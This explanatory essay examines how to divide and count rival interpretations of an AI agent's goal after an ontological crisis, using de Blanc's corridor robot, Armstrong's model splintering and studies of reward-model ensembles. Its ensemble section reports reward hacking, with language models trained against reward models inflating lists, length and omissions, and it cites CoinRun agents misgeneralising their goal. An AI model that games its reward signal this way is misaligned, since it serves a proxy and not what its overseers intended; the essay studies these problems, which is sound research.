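# How to divide and count rival interpretations of an AI's goal

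## What does it mean for an AI's goal to have several interpretations?

An artificial agent is a program, or a robot running one, that chooses its actions to reach a goal. Its designers state the goal in terms of some picture of the world, such as one made up of rooms, people or atoms. If the agent later adopts a more accurate picture, the old statement may fit it in more than one way, giving the goal several interpretations. The agent might then choose an action by simulating a vote or a bargain among the interpretations, or by guarding against the worst of them. Any such procedure starts from a list of interpretations, and two people who agree completely about what the goal might mean could still write different lists, one with two entries and the other with five. The difficulty is to divide and count the entries so that the agent's decision does not depend on how someone happened to write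 the list.

### World models and ontological crises

A world model, or ontology, is the set of states and laws an agent uses to describe its surroundings. Its core task is to predict the next state from the current state and an action, according to *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works. Two theoretical results give reason to expect capable agents to have one. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal world model, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for agents that generalise to new goals.

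A utility function expresses a goal by assigning a number to each state in the world model, with higher numbers for better states. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how probable each resulting state is. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) points out that a utility of 4.3 has meaning only through the preferences it helps to express, and that two functions express the same preferences if they differ only in their zero point and unit.

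The utility function is defined over the states of one particular model, so it may not apply to anything in a new model. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. His opening example is an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and its new model may not refer to them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same problem as one in which the objects we value turn out to be missing from better models of the world. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives a human example, a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the preferences that rested on that faith.

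A designer could avoid this problem by defining the goal over the agent's own inputs, since the set of possible input sequences stays the same even when the agent's beliefs about the world change. De Blanc considered this and found it unsatisfactory because designers care about what the agent does to its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

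Agents that rebuild their own ontology already exist. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that plays the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, where the player sees only pixels and isn't told the objects, the rules or the goal. The system keeps notes in ordinary language on what kinds of object there are and what the goal might be, and it writes a Python program that predicts what each action will do. When predictions fail, it revises the program. When a reward arrives or its notes on the goal change, it restates the goal as a set of conditions on the objects it currently recognises. With Claude Opus 4.8, the system cleared 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4% for efficiency relative to human players, compared with 1.5% for the model alone. But these games give a reward when the player succeeds, so the system eventually gets feedback that corrects a wrong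 restatement. An agent that received its goal once, in the terms of a model it has since given up, gets no such feedback.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed to translate the goal mechanically. His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the state. Suppose the agent has an old model with a utility function U and a new model without one. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic: for each new state it gives a probability distribution over old states, so a new state can correspond half to one old state and half to another. The translated utility of a new state s′ is then the old utility averaged over that distribution:

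U′(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) · U(s), summed over the old states s.

Under this formula, no new state can be valued above the best old state or below the worst one, even if the new model includes possibilities that nobody had considered.

The result now depends on the choice of φ. De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling the states changes nothing, and to be nearly one-to-one when the models are nearly identical in structure. He therefore added a second map, from old states to new ones, and required that each model's predictions could be approximately reproduced by using the other model and translating between them. For example, a state in the new model can be translated into the old model, which predicts the result of moving left, and that result can be translated back. If the maps are good, the answer is about the same as the new model's own prediction.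 The same should hold in the opposite direction, and for sensor readings as well as movements.

The quantity he minimised sums the errors of all these detours. For each state it uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The divergence is zero when the detour's probabilities match the model's, and it grows as the detour gives low probability to outcomes that are likely under the model. It becomes infinite if the detour gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under the model. A small sum therefore means that either model can predict what the other predicts, using the two maps to translate between them, but no part of the sum refers to the goal.

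De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of models, and the computation is infeasible for large ones. He meant it to start a discussion.

### The corridor

His one worked example is a robot in a corridor. The robot starts with a model in which the corridor has four locations in a row. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end it stays where it is. Its sensor detects whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. The goal is to stand at the right end, so location 4 has utility 1 and the others have 0. Then the robot discovers that there are five locations, which raises the question of where it should stand.

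De Blanc thought the right end, now location 5, was the most plausible answer. He allowed that, "stretching plausibility a bit", the robot might stand one step away from the right end, since the corridor is longer than expected. He found any other answer counterintuitive.

He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and makes small changes that lower the sum until no small change does. The search found several such stopping points, called local optima, which may not be the best pairs of maps. He reported the best of ten runs. In that result, new locations 1, 2, 4 and 5 correspond almost exactly to old locations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the new middle location is split about evenly between old locations 2 and 3. Using this map to translate the old utility function gives location 5 a utility of 1 and every other location 0, which agrees with his intuition.

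The runner-up lost because of the sensor readings. To give new location 4 the full utility, the map would have to send it to the old right end with certainty. But the sensor reports "right end" at the old right end and "neither end" at new location 4. The detour would therefore rule out the reading that the new model predicts with certainty, and the sum would be infinite. The choice depends on the sensor readings and ignores what the designer had in mind. If the designer chose old location 4 because a charging point stands three steps from the door at the left end, location 4 is still the right place to be, but de Blanc's method sends the robot past it.

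Some goals may escape the problem. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examines when a hidden quantity in one model is certain to be recoverable from another model that makes the same predictions about some pair of observations, however differently the other model works inside. The quantity must be readable from either observation alone and must account for everything the two observations have in common. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium qualifies, because every large chunk of the gas reveals it and, once it is known, one chunk provides no further information about another. Although the paper does not frame this result in terms of goals, it implies that a goal stated in temperature would carry over to any new model that meets the theorem's conditions, which is a more hopeful view of de Blanc's opening case. The corridor has no such guarantee, because its old and new models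 disagree about the observations. After three moves from the left end, the old model predicts that the right-end sensor will fire and the new model predicts that it will not.

### Four descriptions of two places

An interpretation is one way of reading the old goal in the new world model, written as a utility function over the new states. The following four interpretations extend de Blanc's example, but the list is not his.

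| Interpretation | Description | Location it picks out among the old four | Location it picks out among the new five | Utilities of new locations 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | where the right-end sensor fires | 4 | 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| R2 | where moving right changes nothing | 4 | 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| F1 | three steps from the left end | 4 | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| F2 | one step short of the right end | 3 | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |

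R and F, without numbers, stand for location 5 and location 4, each as a single interpretation. In the old corridor, R1, R2 and F1 all correctly describe location 4, but F2 describes location 3. The robot never had any reason to stand there, so nobody could have inferred F2 from the old goal. F2 is de Blanc's barely plausible answer, an adjustment that makes sense only to someone who has just learned that the corridor is longer than it seemed.

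This is also why more experience of the old corridor would not have helped. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study an AI that infers a goal from human feedback. They treat the value of a course of action as a sum over features, each weighted by how strongly it is present and how much the human likes it, and they show that feedback may not determine this value uniquely. The corridor is not one of their cases, but we can infer a similar ambiguity there. Let a be the value of "the right-end sensor fires" and b the value of "three steps from the left end". In the four-location corridor the two features always occur together, so a utility of 1 at the old right end implies only that a + b = 1. Setting a = 1 gives R1, setting b = 1 gives F1, and every mixture in between fits just as well, so a list of interpretations that includes R and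 F is a selection from a continuum.

### Armstrong on goals that break down between models

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, called the general phenomenon model splintering. On his account, most human concepts are labels for bundles of features that happen to occur together, and a concept splinters when those features stop occurring together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, gives the definition of death as an example. Before the twentieth century, a stopped heart was a good definition because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain came with it. A police AI that still used that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The primer also cites agents trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand side. When experimenters moved the coin, the agents tended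 to ignore it and run to the right. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand side" had earned the same reward throughout training, much as R1 and F1 did in the short corridor.

An AI can learn about a new feature without its reward splintering. Armstrong imagines an AI whose reward depends on whether people click "I'm happy" after dealing with it. The AI notices that the people who click also smile, so its reward might now be about clicks or about smiles. As long as the two go together, pursuing either one secures the other. They stop going together when smiling people leave without filling in the survey and bored people click at random. Armstrong would then say that the reward itself has splintered, meaning that there are several simple ways to extend it to the new model, all of which fit the old cases but disagree about situations that can really occur. By this test, R1 and F1 are a splintered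 goal, since the robot cannot stand in two places at once, but R1 and R2 are not, at least in this corridor.

Armstrong would first have the AI ask people about the extensions that conflict most. But people's own concepts splinter too, and their answers may depend on how the AI frames the question. In that case, Armstrong suggests accepting that several extrapolations are possible and taking a conservative mix of them all. One candidate is a smooth minimum, which gives the most weight to the interpretation that rates an option lowest but still counts the others. The suggestion leaves open which extrapolations to include. For the corridor goal, there could be two, four, or the whole continuum between a = 1 and b = 1.

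### Parties, weights and clones

There are four main candidates for a rule that combines interpretations. A voting rule ranks the options under each interpretation and then counts the rankings. A bargaining rule looks for an option that is better, under every interpretation, than the disagreement point, which is the outcome assumed to follow if there is no agreement. A weighted average multiplies each option's utility under each interpretation by that interpretation's weight, adds the results and takes the option with the highest total. A worst-case rule, or maximin, takes the option whose lowest value under any interpretation is highest.

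A party is an interpretation, or a group of interpretations, with its own vote, seat or place in a bargain. A party's weight is its share of influence on the decision. Weight can differ from credence, the probability that the interpretation is right, although many proposals set the two equal. A clone is an interpretation that agrees with another on everything the decision rule uses. R2 is a clone of R1 for any rule that uses only the utilities of the five locations, because their rows in the table are the same. It is harder to say how much two descriptions should have to agree to count as one interpretation.

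There are two ways to add a clone to a list. In the list {R, F}, each party starts with a weight of 1/2. Splitting replaces a party with several copies that share its weight, so R1 and R2 get 1/4 each and F keeps 1/2. Duplication adds a copy with a full weight of its own. If every entry counts equally, R1, R2 and F then get 1/3 each, and location 5's share of the total weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

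Yet {R, F} and {R1, R2, F} describe the same disagreement. As utilities, the shorter list contains (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), and the longer list contains the same two functions with the first repeated. The entries of the longer list therefore conflict only over options on which R and F already conflicted. The robot has learned nothing new about its designer or the corridor. Someone has just thought of a second way to say "location 5". If they had instead thought of a second way to say "location 4", the list would be {R, F1, F2}, and equal weights would give two thirds to F instead of R.

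## When do two descriptions count as the same interpretation?

The lists {R, F} and {R1, R2, F} differ only in whether R1 and R2 count as one interpretation or two. The agent or its designer needs a rule of individuation to decide when two descriptions are the same interpretation. The obvious candidates range from very fine rules, which separate almost every description, to very coarse ones.

### From wording to available options

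The finest standard merges two descriptions only if they have the same wording or correspond to the same translation map from new states to old ones. Using wording makes the list depend on accidents of language, and using maps can count a single utility function infinitely many times. In de Blanc's best result, for example, the new middle location corresponds about half to old location 2 and half to old location 3. Both old locations have utility 0, so a map that sends the middle location entirely to location 2, or splits it between the two in any other proportion, gives the same utilities.

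A coarser standard merges descriptions that give the same utility function, ignoring differences of scale and zero point. A still coarser one merges descriptions that rank all possible options in the same order. These two standards coincide if the options include gambles, by a well-known result of expected utility theory, but they can differ if the options are only the locations themselves. Suppose one interpretation gives locations 4 and 5 utilities of 0.9 and 1, another gives them 0.1 and 1, and both give every other location 0. Both rank location 5 first and location 4 second. But location 4 for certain has a higher expected utility than a coin toss between locations 5 and 1 under the first interpretation (0.9 to 0.5), and a lower one under the second (0.1 to 0.5).

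Under the coarsest standard, two descriptions count as the same interpretation if they rank the currently available options in the same order. For example, R1, R2, F1 and F2 all give locations 1 to 3 a utility of 0, so they count as one interpretation on a day when the robot's owner restricts it to those locations.

The results also depend on which situations count as possible. In the five-location corridor, F1 and F2 both pick out location 4. If the corridor turns out to have six locations, F1 still picks out location 4, three steps from the left end, but F2 picks out location 5, one step short of the right end. R1 and R2 differ if an obstacle blocks movement between locations 3 and 4. The right-end sensor still fires only at location 5, but moving right changes nothing at either location 3 or location 5, so R2 gives both a utility of 1.

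| Standard of sameness | Number of interpretations, counting only this five-location corridor | Number, counting every corridor the robot could conceivably be in |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording | 4 | 4 |
| Same utility function, up to scale and zero point | 2 (R1 = R2, F1 = F2) | 4 |
| Same ranking of all possible options | 2 (R1 = R2, F1 = F2) | 4 |
| Same ranking of available options | 2 if the robot may go anywhere, 1 if it must stay in locations 1 to 3 | Not applicable, as every available option is in this corridor |

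Merging utility functions that differ in scale or zero point can also change the decision, because some rules use both. With equal weights on R and F, locations 4 and 5 tie at 1/2 in a weighted average. Multiplying F's utilities by ten breaks the tie, giving location 4 a score of 5 and location 5 a score of 0.5. Adding 2 to all of F's utilities instead keeps the tie but changes the result of maximin, because location 5's lowest value rises to 1 while every other location's stays at 0. Neither change affects a vote, which uses only rankings. So for weighted averages and maximin, differences in scale and zero point can safely be ignored only once all the interpretations are on a common scale.

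### Gustafsson on possible and available options

The same problem arises in decisions under ignorance, where an agent can list the states the world might be in but has no probabilities for them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proved that every plausible rule for such decisions depends on how one divides the states, so changing the rule does not easily avoid the problem. He then considered two principles for dividing them. Under the first, two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Under the second, two states are distinct if and only if some possible option has different outcomes in them.

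Gustafsson's principle for outcomes is a variation on one by the philosopher John Broome, who treated outcomes as distinct if and only if rationality permits a preference between them. The two principles differ on outcomes so hard to compare that rationality forbids both preferring one and calling them equally good. Broome's counts such outcomes as the same, while Gustafsson's counts them as distinct.

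Gustafsson's principle for states of nature has a natural counterpart for interpretations: two interpretations are distinct if and only if they give some possible option different values. This is an inference, and the match is imperfect because in his cases an option leads to different outcomes in different states. But standing at location 4 is the same outcome under R and F, and only its value differs, so the counterpart needs a common scale for values.

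Gustafsson chose the word "possible" over "available" because "available" would violate Expansion Consistency, the condition that adding an option must not change the ranking of the options already there. The same problem arises in the corridor. Suppose that interpretations count as distinct only if they disagree about an available option, and that each distinct interpretation gets an equal weight. The robot can stand at location 4 or location 5. F1 and F2 agree about both, so the list is {R, F} and the two locations tie at 1/2. Then someone opens a second corridor, with six locations, and the robot can also stand at location 5 there. F2 gives this option a utility of 1 and F1 gives it 0, so they now count as two interpretations. On the list {R, F1, F2}, location 4 in the original corridor rises to 2/3 and location 5 falls to 1/3. The new option also scores 1/3, so the robot won't choose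 it, but adding it has broken the tie between the original two.

But considering every possible act may make the list of states endless. Gustafsson admits that his proposal would probably "explode the number of states of nature", because for almost any way of splitting a state, some possible act would have different outcomes in the two parts. The severity of this problem depends on which preferences are rational. If it is rationally permissible to care about any difference whatsoever, two outcomes that differ only in the colour of the corridor wall are distinct.

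Interpretations multiply just as easily. Consider the goal "stand three steps from the left end, but if the corridor has more than n locations, stand at the right end". Each whole number n from 5 upward gives a different goal. Any two of these goals disagree in some possible corridor, so they all count as distinct, even though they all pick out location 4 in the robot's actual corridor. If each gets equal weight, a designer who favours location 4 can make that location win by listing enough of them. Gustafsson aimed to show that this problem affects all plausible rules, and did not claim to have solved it.

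### Situations the agent might face

In 2014, Gustafsson and Torpman proposed a compromise for moral theories, which was to consider only situations the agent might actually face. It was part of their defence of My Favourite Theory, the view that someone unsure which moral theory is right should follow the one they think most likely to be right.

My Favourite Theory needs a standard for when two theories are the same. Without one, it "simply fails to function", as Newberry and Ord (2021) put it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, give the example of Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in a form of utilitarianism that requires her to kill and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so under My Favourite Theory she should kill. She then learns that there are two subtly different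 forms of utilitarianism, and gives each 30%. The theory that forbids killing now has her highest credence, so she should refrain, although she is as confident as before that some form of utilitarianism is right.

Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as one exactly when the person choosing is certain never to face a case in which the theories differ on what to do. Sophie could then keep treating her two forms of utilitarianism as one, provided she was certain that they would never differ on any choice she faced.

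MacAskill and Ord reply that real people are almost never certain of this. Their example is Tracy, who can produce a larger total benefit that is unequally distributed (option A) or a slightly smaller one that is equally distributed (option B). She has 2% credence in utilitarianism, which favours A, and 98% in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off and favours B. But she isn't sure how much extra weight is right, so she divides her credence among 98 versions of prioritarianism, at 1% each. All 98 versions favour B here, and they differ only in some very rare cases. Since Tracy can't rule those cases out, the versions count as 98 separate theories under the standard. Utilitarianism is then the theory she has most credence in, so she should choose A while being almost certain that A is wrong.

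This is a strong objection to combining the standard with My Favourite Theory, but a weaker one to the standard itself. Tracy's credence in the 98 versions still adds up to 98%, so a rule that chooses the option most likely to be permissible would select B however finely she divided them. Newberry and Ord make the same point about that rule and about averaging the theories' values by credence. Dividing a theory doesn't change the result under these rules because it also divides the theory's credence. It can change the result if every theory gets equal weight. If Tracy had 98% credence in utilitarianism and spread the other 2% over the 98 versions of prioritarianism, a vote with one ballot per theory would go to prioritarianism by 98 to 1.

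Applying Gustafsson and Torpman's standard to the corridor is again an inference. The standard would merge R1 and R2 only if the robot were certain that it would never meet an obstacle, and F1 and F2 only if it were certain that the corridor would never turn out to be longer. A robot that has just found a fifth location in a corridor it thought had four has little basis for such certainty. In ontological crises generally, the agent has several interpretations to sort out because its old model was wrong. That error is also evidence that the new model may be wrong, so the standard would likely merge very few interpretations.

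### Goals that the evidence cannot separate

A different approach, suggested by research on reward learning, is to merge the goals that the evidence cannot separate. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes how an agent behaves and infers its reward function, which gives a number to each step the agent can take. Different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, groups reward functions into classes, where two functions share a class if they would produce exactly the same data. He also groups them by how the result will be used. If the purpose is to find the best policy, the best rule for what to do in each state, then two functions belong together if they have the same best policies. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for that purpose if reward functions that would produce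 the same data always have the same best policies.

Skalse proves that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, in a given environment, only if they differ by some combination of three changes:

- Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action and leaves the action's average reward unchanged.
- Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards one step later.

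Under potential shaping, the agent gains on entering a state what it loses on leaving, so the value of every policy shifts by the same amount, as it would with a change of zero point. We can infer that, for a choice between policies, merging two interpretations that differ only by potential shaping is harmless in a vote or a weighted average but may change the result of maximin. Merging two that differ only by redistribution is harmless under all three methods, because redistribution doesn't change the value of any policy.

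If an agent makes mistakes in a regular way, taking better actions more often than worse ones, its behaviour can determine the reward function up to redistribution and potential shaping, so all the reward functions that fit the data rank the policies identically. If the agent always acts optimally, its behaviour shows which policies are best but usually not how the others rank, which is too little information for combining interpretations. For example, location 5 is the best choice whether the utilities of locations 4 and 5 are 0.9 and 1 or 0 and 1. But averaging the first pair with F puts location 4 ahead, 0.95 to 0.5, while averaging the second pair with F gives a tie.

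Even the stronger guarantee holds only in the environment that produced the data. Skalse gives the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right ends up directly to the right or on either of the two diagonals, with equal probability. He describes two reward functions that both favour moving right on this grid, so behaviour there cannot distinguish them. One of them penalises a step directly to the right but gives a larger bonus for one of the diagonals. On a grid where every move succeeds, moving right never earns the bonus, and that function favours moving left. Skalse also shows that changing how one action works in one state is enough to put some reward functions that fit the old data as far apart as his distance measure allows. An agent that has changed its world model has usually changed its view of how actions work, so it cannot rely on equivalences that held under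 the old model.

The classes can also be very large. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that, for a common model of imperfect agents, the logarithm of the probability of each action is a reward function that fits the behaviour. So the class that contains an agent's true goal also contains a reward for doing whatever the agent usually does. Human judgements can be even less informative. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a person's choice between two options as the joint result of reward, attention and default leanings. For any reward function, some set of default leanings reproduces the person's choices exactly. If we merged all the goals that such choices could not separate, every goal, including R and F, would become a single interpretation.

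Failing to separate two goals with the evidence is not enough reason to merge them, because merging them would erase the disagreement the agent is trying to resolve. Lang and Forré's model gives a way to state what else is needed. In it, a person judges what the AI did by the features they believe are present. The feedback therefore can't rule out any change to the features' values that leaves all of the person's judgements the same. The only harmless changes among these are the ones that also leave the true value of every possible course of action the same.

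In one of their examples, a person evaluates four blocks of code and doesn't notice a security vulnerability in one of them. The feedback then fits a goal that adds a point for every vulnerability just as well as it fits the person's true goal. The two goals agree on all four judgements but disagree about real code, so merging them would be a serious mistake. The ambiguity disappears if the person also sees a fifth block and notices the vulnerability in it. Similarly, in the corridor, shifting value from "three steps from the left end" to "the right-end sensor fires" made no difference in the old model but turns F1 into R1 in the new one.

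Lang and Forré also explain how goals stated in different vocabularies can be the same. They imagine a hand that can press a button on a two-by-two grid. One vocabulary for describing its behaviour has a feature for each of the 80 combinations of a state and an action. Another treats rotations and reflections of the grid as the same, which leaves 11 features. A linear ontology translation is a linear function that converts feature strengths in one vocabulary into feature strengths in the other. If it also converts the person's beliefs about what they observe, every goal that can be stated in the 11 features can be stated in the 80. A goal that can be stated in both vocabularies should therefore count once.

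The reverse does not hold, because the 80 features also allow goals that treat mirror images differently, such as one that rewards pressing in one arrangement and penalises it in the mirror image. In the example, the person sees the grid from below and cannot tell certain mirror images apart, so their feedback can't exclude such a goal. Lang and Forré exclude it by assuming that the person doesn't care about orientation, which is reasonable for buttons but does not follow from the feedback.

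These results support a fairly strict standard. Merging two interpretations is harmless if they give the same value to every option that the new model allows, or if their values differ only in ways that don't affect the decision rule's output. By this standard, R1 and R2 count as one interpretation as long as the new model has no obstacles, and as two if obstacles are added.

### Interpretations that are close but not identical

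Merging interpretations that are close enough has a problem, because closeness is not transitive: one interpretation can be close to a second, and the second to a third, when the first and third are far apart. The problem arises, for example, if we require only a high probability that two interpretations never disagree, where Gustafsson and Torpman require certainty. The reason to merge is that it may seem excessive to list R1 and R2 separately because of an obstacle that will probably never appear.

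Interpretation M is halfway between R and F and gives locations 4 and 5 a utility of 1/2 each. We can define the distance between two interpretations as the largest difference in the utility they give to any location, and allow interpretations to share a group if they are no more than 0.6 apart. M is 0.5 from both R and F, so it can join either of them. R and F are 1 apart, so they can't be in the same group. The threshold doesn't determine which one M should join. The table shows the results for both groupings if each group gets equal weight and uses the average of its members' utilities.

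| Grouping | Score of location 4 | Score of location 5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| {R, M} and {F} | 0.625 | 0.375 | Location 4 |
| {R} and {M, F} | 0.375 | 0.625 | Location 5 |
| No merging | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |

M is neutral between the two locations, but the robot's choice now depends entirely on how M is grouped. Grouping M with R even puts R at a disadvantage, because M dilutes the group's support for location 5 without adding to the group's weight.

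A different measure of distance would not help. The measures that Skalse uses for reward functions all satisfy the triangle inequality: the distance from R to F is at most the distance from R to M plus the distance from M to F. If both of those distances are zero, so is the distance from R to F, which is why exact agreement always produces a unique grouping. But if R and F are each within a threshold of 0.6 of M, the inequality guarantees only that they are within 1.2 of each other.

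Merging any two interpretations linked by a chain of close neighbours would give a unique grouping, but it could make R and F count as the same interpretation even though they disagree completely about where to stand. There is a continuum of mixtures between R and F, and a list that included enough of them would link the two in steps of 0.01. Alternatively, we could draw no boundaries, keep every interpretation on the list, and give less weight to those with close neighbours.

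## Do AI systems produce near-duplicate interpretations in practice?

The closest existing example of several interpretations of one goal is a set of reward models trained on the same human judgements. A reward model is a program that scores a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. Developers train it on preference data (pairs of answers marked with the one a person preferred), then train the chatbot to earn high scores. Each reward model is therefore a utility function over answers, and each one in the set is an interpretation of the same goal based on the same evidence.

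The likeness to ontological crises is imperfect because no world model has to change. Instead, the answers that need scoring change, because a chatbot optimised for high scores drifts towards answers unlike any in the preference data. The reward models also usually differ because of random numbers used in training, not because someone thought of a second meaning for the goal. Applying the results below to ontological crises is therefore an inference, and it is most reasonable for an agent that would produce its interpretations in the same way, by running one learning procedure several times.

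### Ensembles that differ only by chance

An ensemble is a set of models whose outputs are combined. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving hoped that disagreement within an ensemble would show where reward models were unreliable. They made several copies of one language model pretrained to predict text and gave each copy a new random final layer. They then fine-tuned (further trained) the copies on different samples of the same comparisons between summaries.

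Using the copies' disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons for people to label produced no better a reward model than choosing them at random. In a separate test where the right probabilities were known, disagreement correlated only weakly with the copies' actual error (0.36 at most). Gleave and Irving suspected that starting every copy from the same pretrained model had made them too similar.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the models' starting values and the sample of text they saw. They fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. From these they built five-member pretrain ensembles, whose members had different pretraining seeds, and five-member finetune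 ensembles, whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new examples like those they were trained on. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy in judging summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often and tended to overrate the same summaries.

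Eisenstein and colleagues combined the members' scores by taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement. They first had to deal with the zero-point problem from the previous section. Preference data shows only which answer is better, so a model fits the data equally well if a constant is added to all its scores for one question. If each model has its own constant, the median and the minimum are meaningless. The researchers therefore added a training term that pulled the sum of each pair of scores towards zero.

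They then had the reward models select summaries from a larger set, and used a bigger reward model to compare these with ordinary summaries. With the mean rule and the largest models, the selected summary won 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 90% for a pretrain ensemble. Five members from one base gained less than half as much as five from different bases. The choice of rule made little difference. The mean was usually at or near the top, the mean minus the standard deviation was slightly better for small models on the Reddit task, and taking the lowest score, as maximin does, was worse overall.

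Ensembles also reduced reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors. When the researchers trained language models to maximize the scores, the bigger reward model's rating sometimes fell while the training score kept rising. This happened most with single reward models, often with finetune ensembles, and with pretrain ensembles only when their members were the smallest size.

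But some hacks survived even in pretrain ensembles. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of answers were lists, and training against the ensemble raised the share to about 50%. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The members shared these errors, so combining their scores could not reveal them. In the corridor example, such an ensemble would be a list with five versions of R and no F.

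### Ensembles on a shared base

Pretraining is expensive, so developers have a strong incentive to build ensembles on one base model. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, did this with Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. They partly trained one reward model, then attached nine more heads, which are final layers that turn the base's output into a score. They then froze the base and trained only the ten heads, which had 20,480 adjustable numbers in total. The ensemble took 9.34 GB, compared with roughly 90 GB for ten separate models.

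The design limits how different the heads can be. For each answer, the base computes a vector h of 2,048 numbers, and head i gives the score wᵢ · h, a weighted sum of those numbers. The average of the ten scores is ((w₁ + … + w₁₀)/10) · h, which a single head could have given. No head can use information about an answer that the base leaves out of h.

Banerjee and colleagues found that the heads' scores for the same answer varied widely. The gap between the scores of a preferred and a rejected answer also varied, so the heads differed by more than a constant. They took this as evidence of real disagreement about preferences. However, the gap would also vary if one head's scores were twice another's, even though those two heads would rank every pair of answers the same way. A better test of whether the heads are distinct interpretations would be how often they rank answers differently.

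The variation was still useful. Banerjee and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2, to be more cautious about answers on which the heads disagreed. This cut the risk of ending up worse than the original model from 29% to 5%, as judged by a larger reward model. Near-copies can evidently help measure noise in training even if they all express the same interpretation.

Changing the base model can matter more than changing the random seed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models, some built on Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. The models scored possible replies to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and those built on Llama to words about individual achievement, such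 as "success". The difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings, and they traced it to the pretrained models.

The preference data left part of the goal unspecified, and the base model determined the rest. Suppose a developer had one reward model built on each base model, then trained four more on Gemma with the same data. If each reward model had one vote, "love" would gain support even though nobody had added any information about what people value.

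### Mistakes shared by different models

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

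Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel of models is worth, using a formula from survey statistics:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, the panel is worth k judges, and if r is 1, it is worth only one. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows or contradicts. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 judges. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so no number of equally correlated models could be worth more than about 2.6.

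Two other studies found even higher correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) examined rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The effective numbers in the table are the published ones, except the one for the forecasts, which comes from Kohli's formula.

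| Study | Task | Answers combined | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | How one sentence relates to another | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | Which of two chatbot answers is better | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
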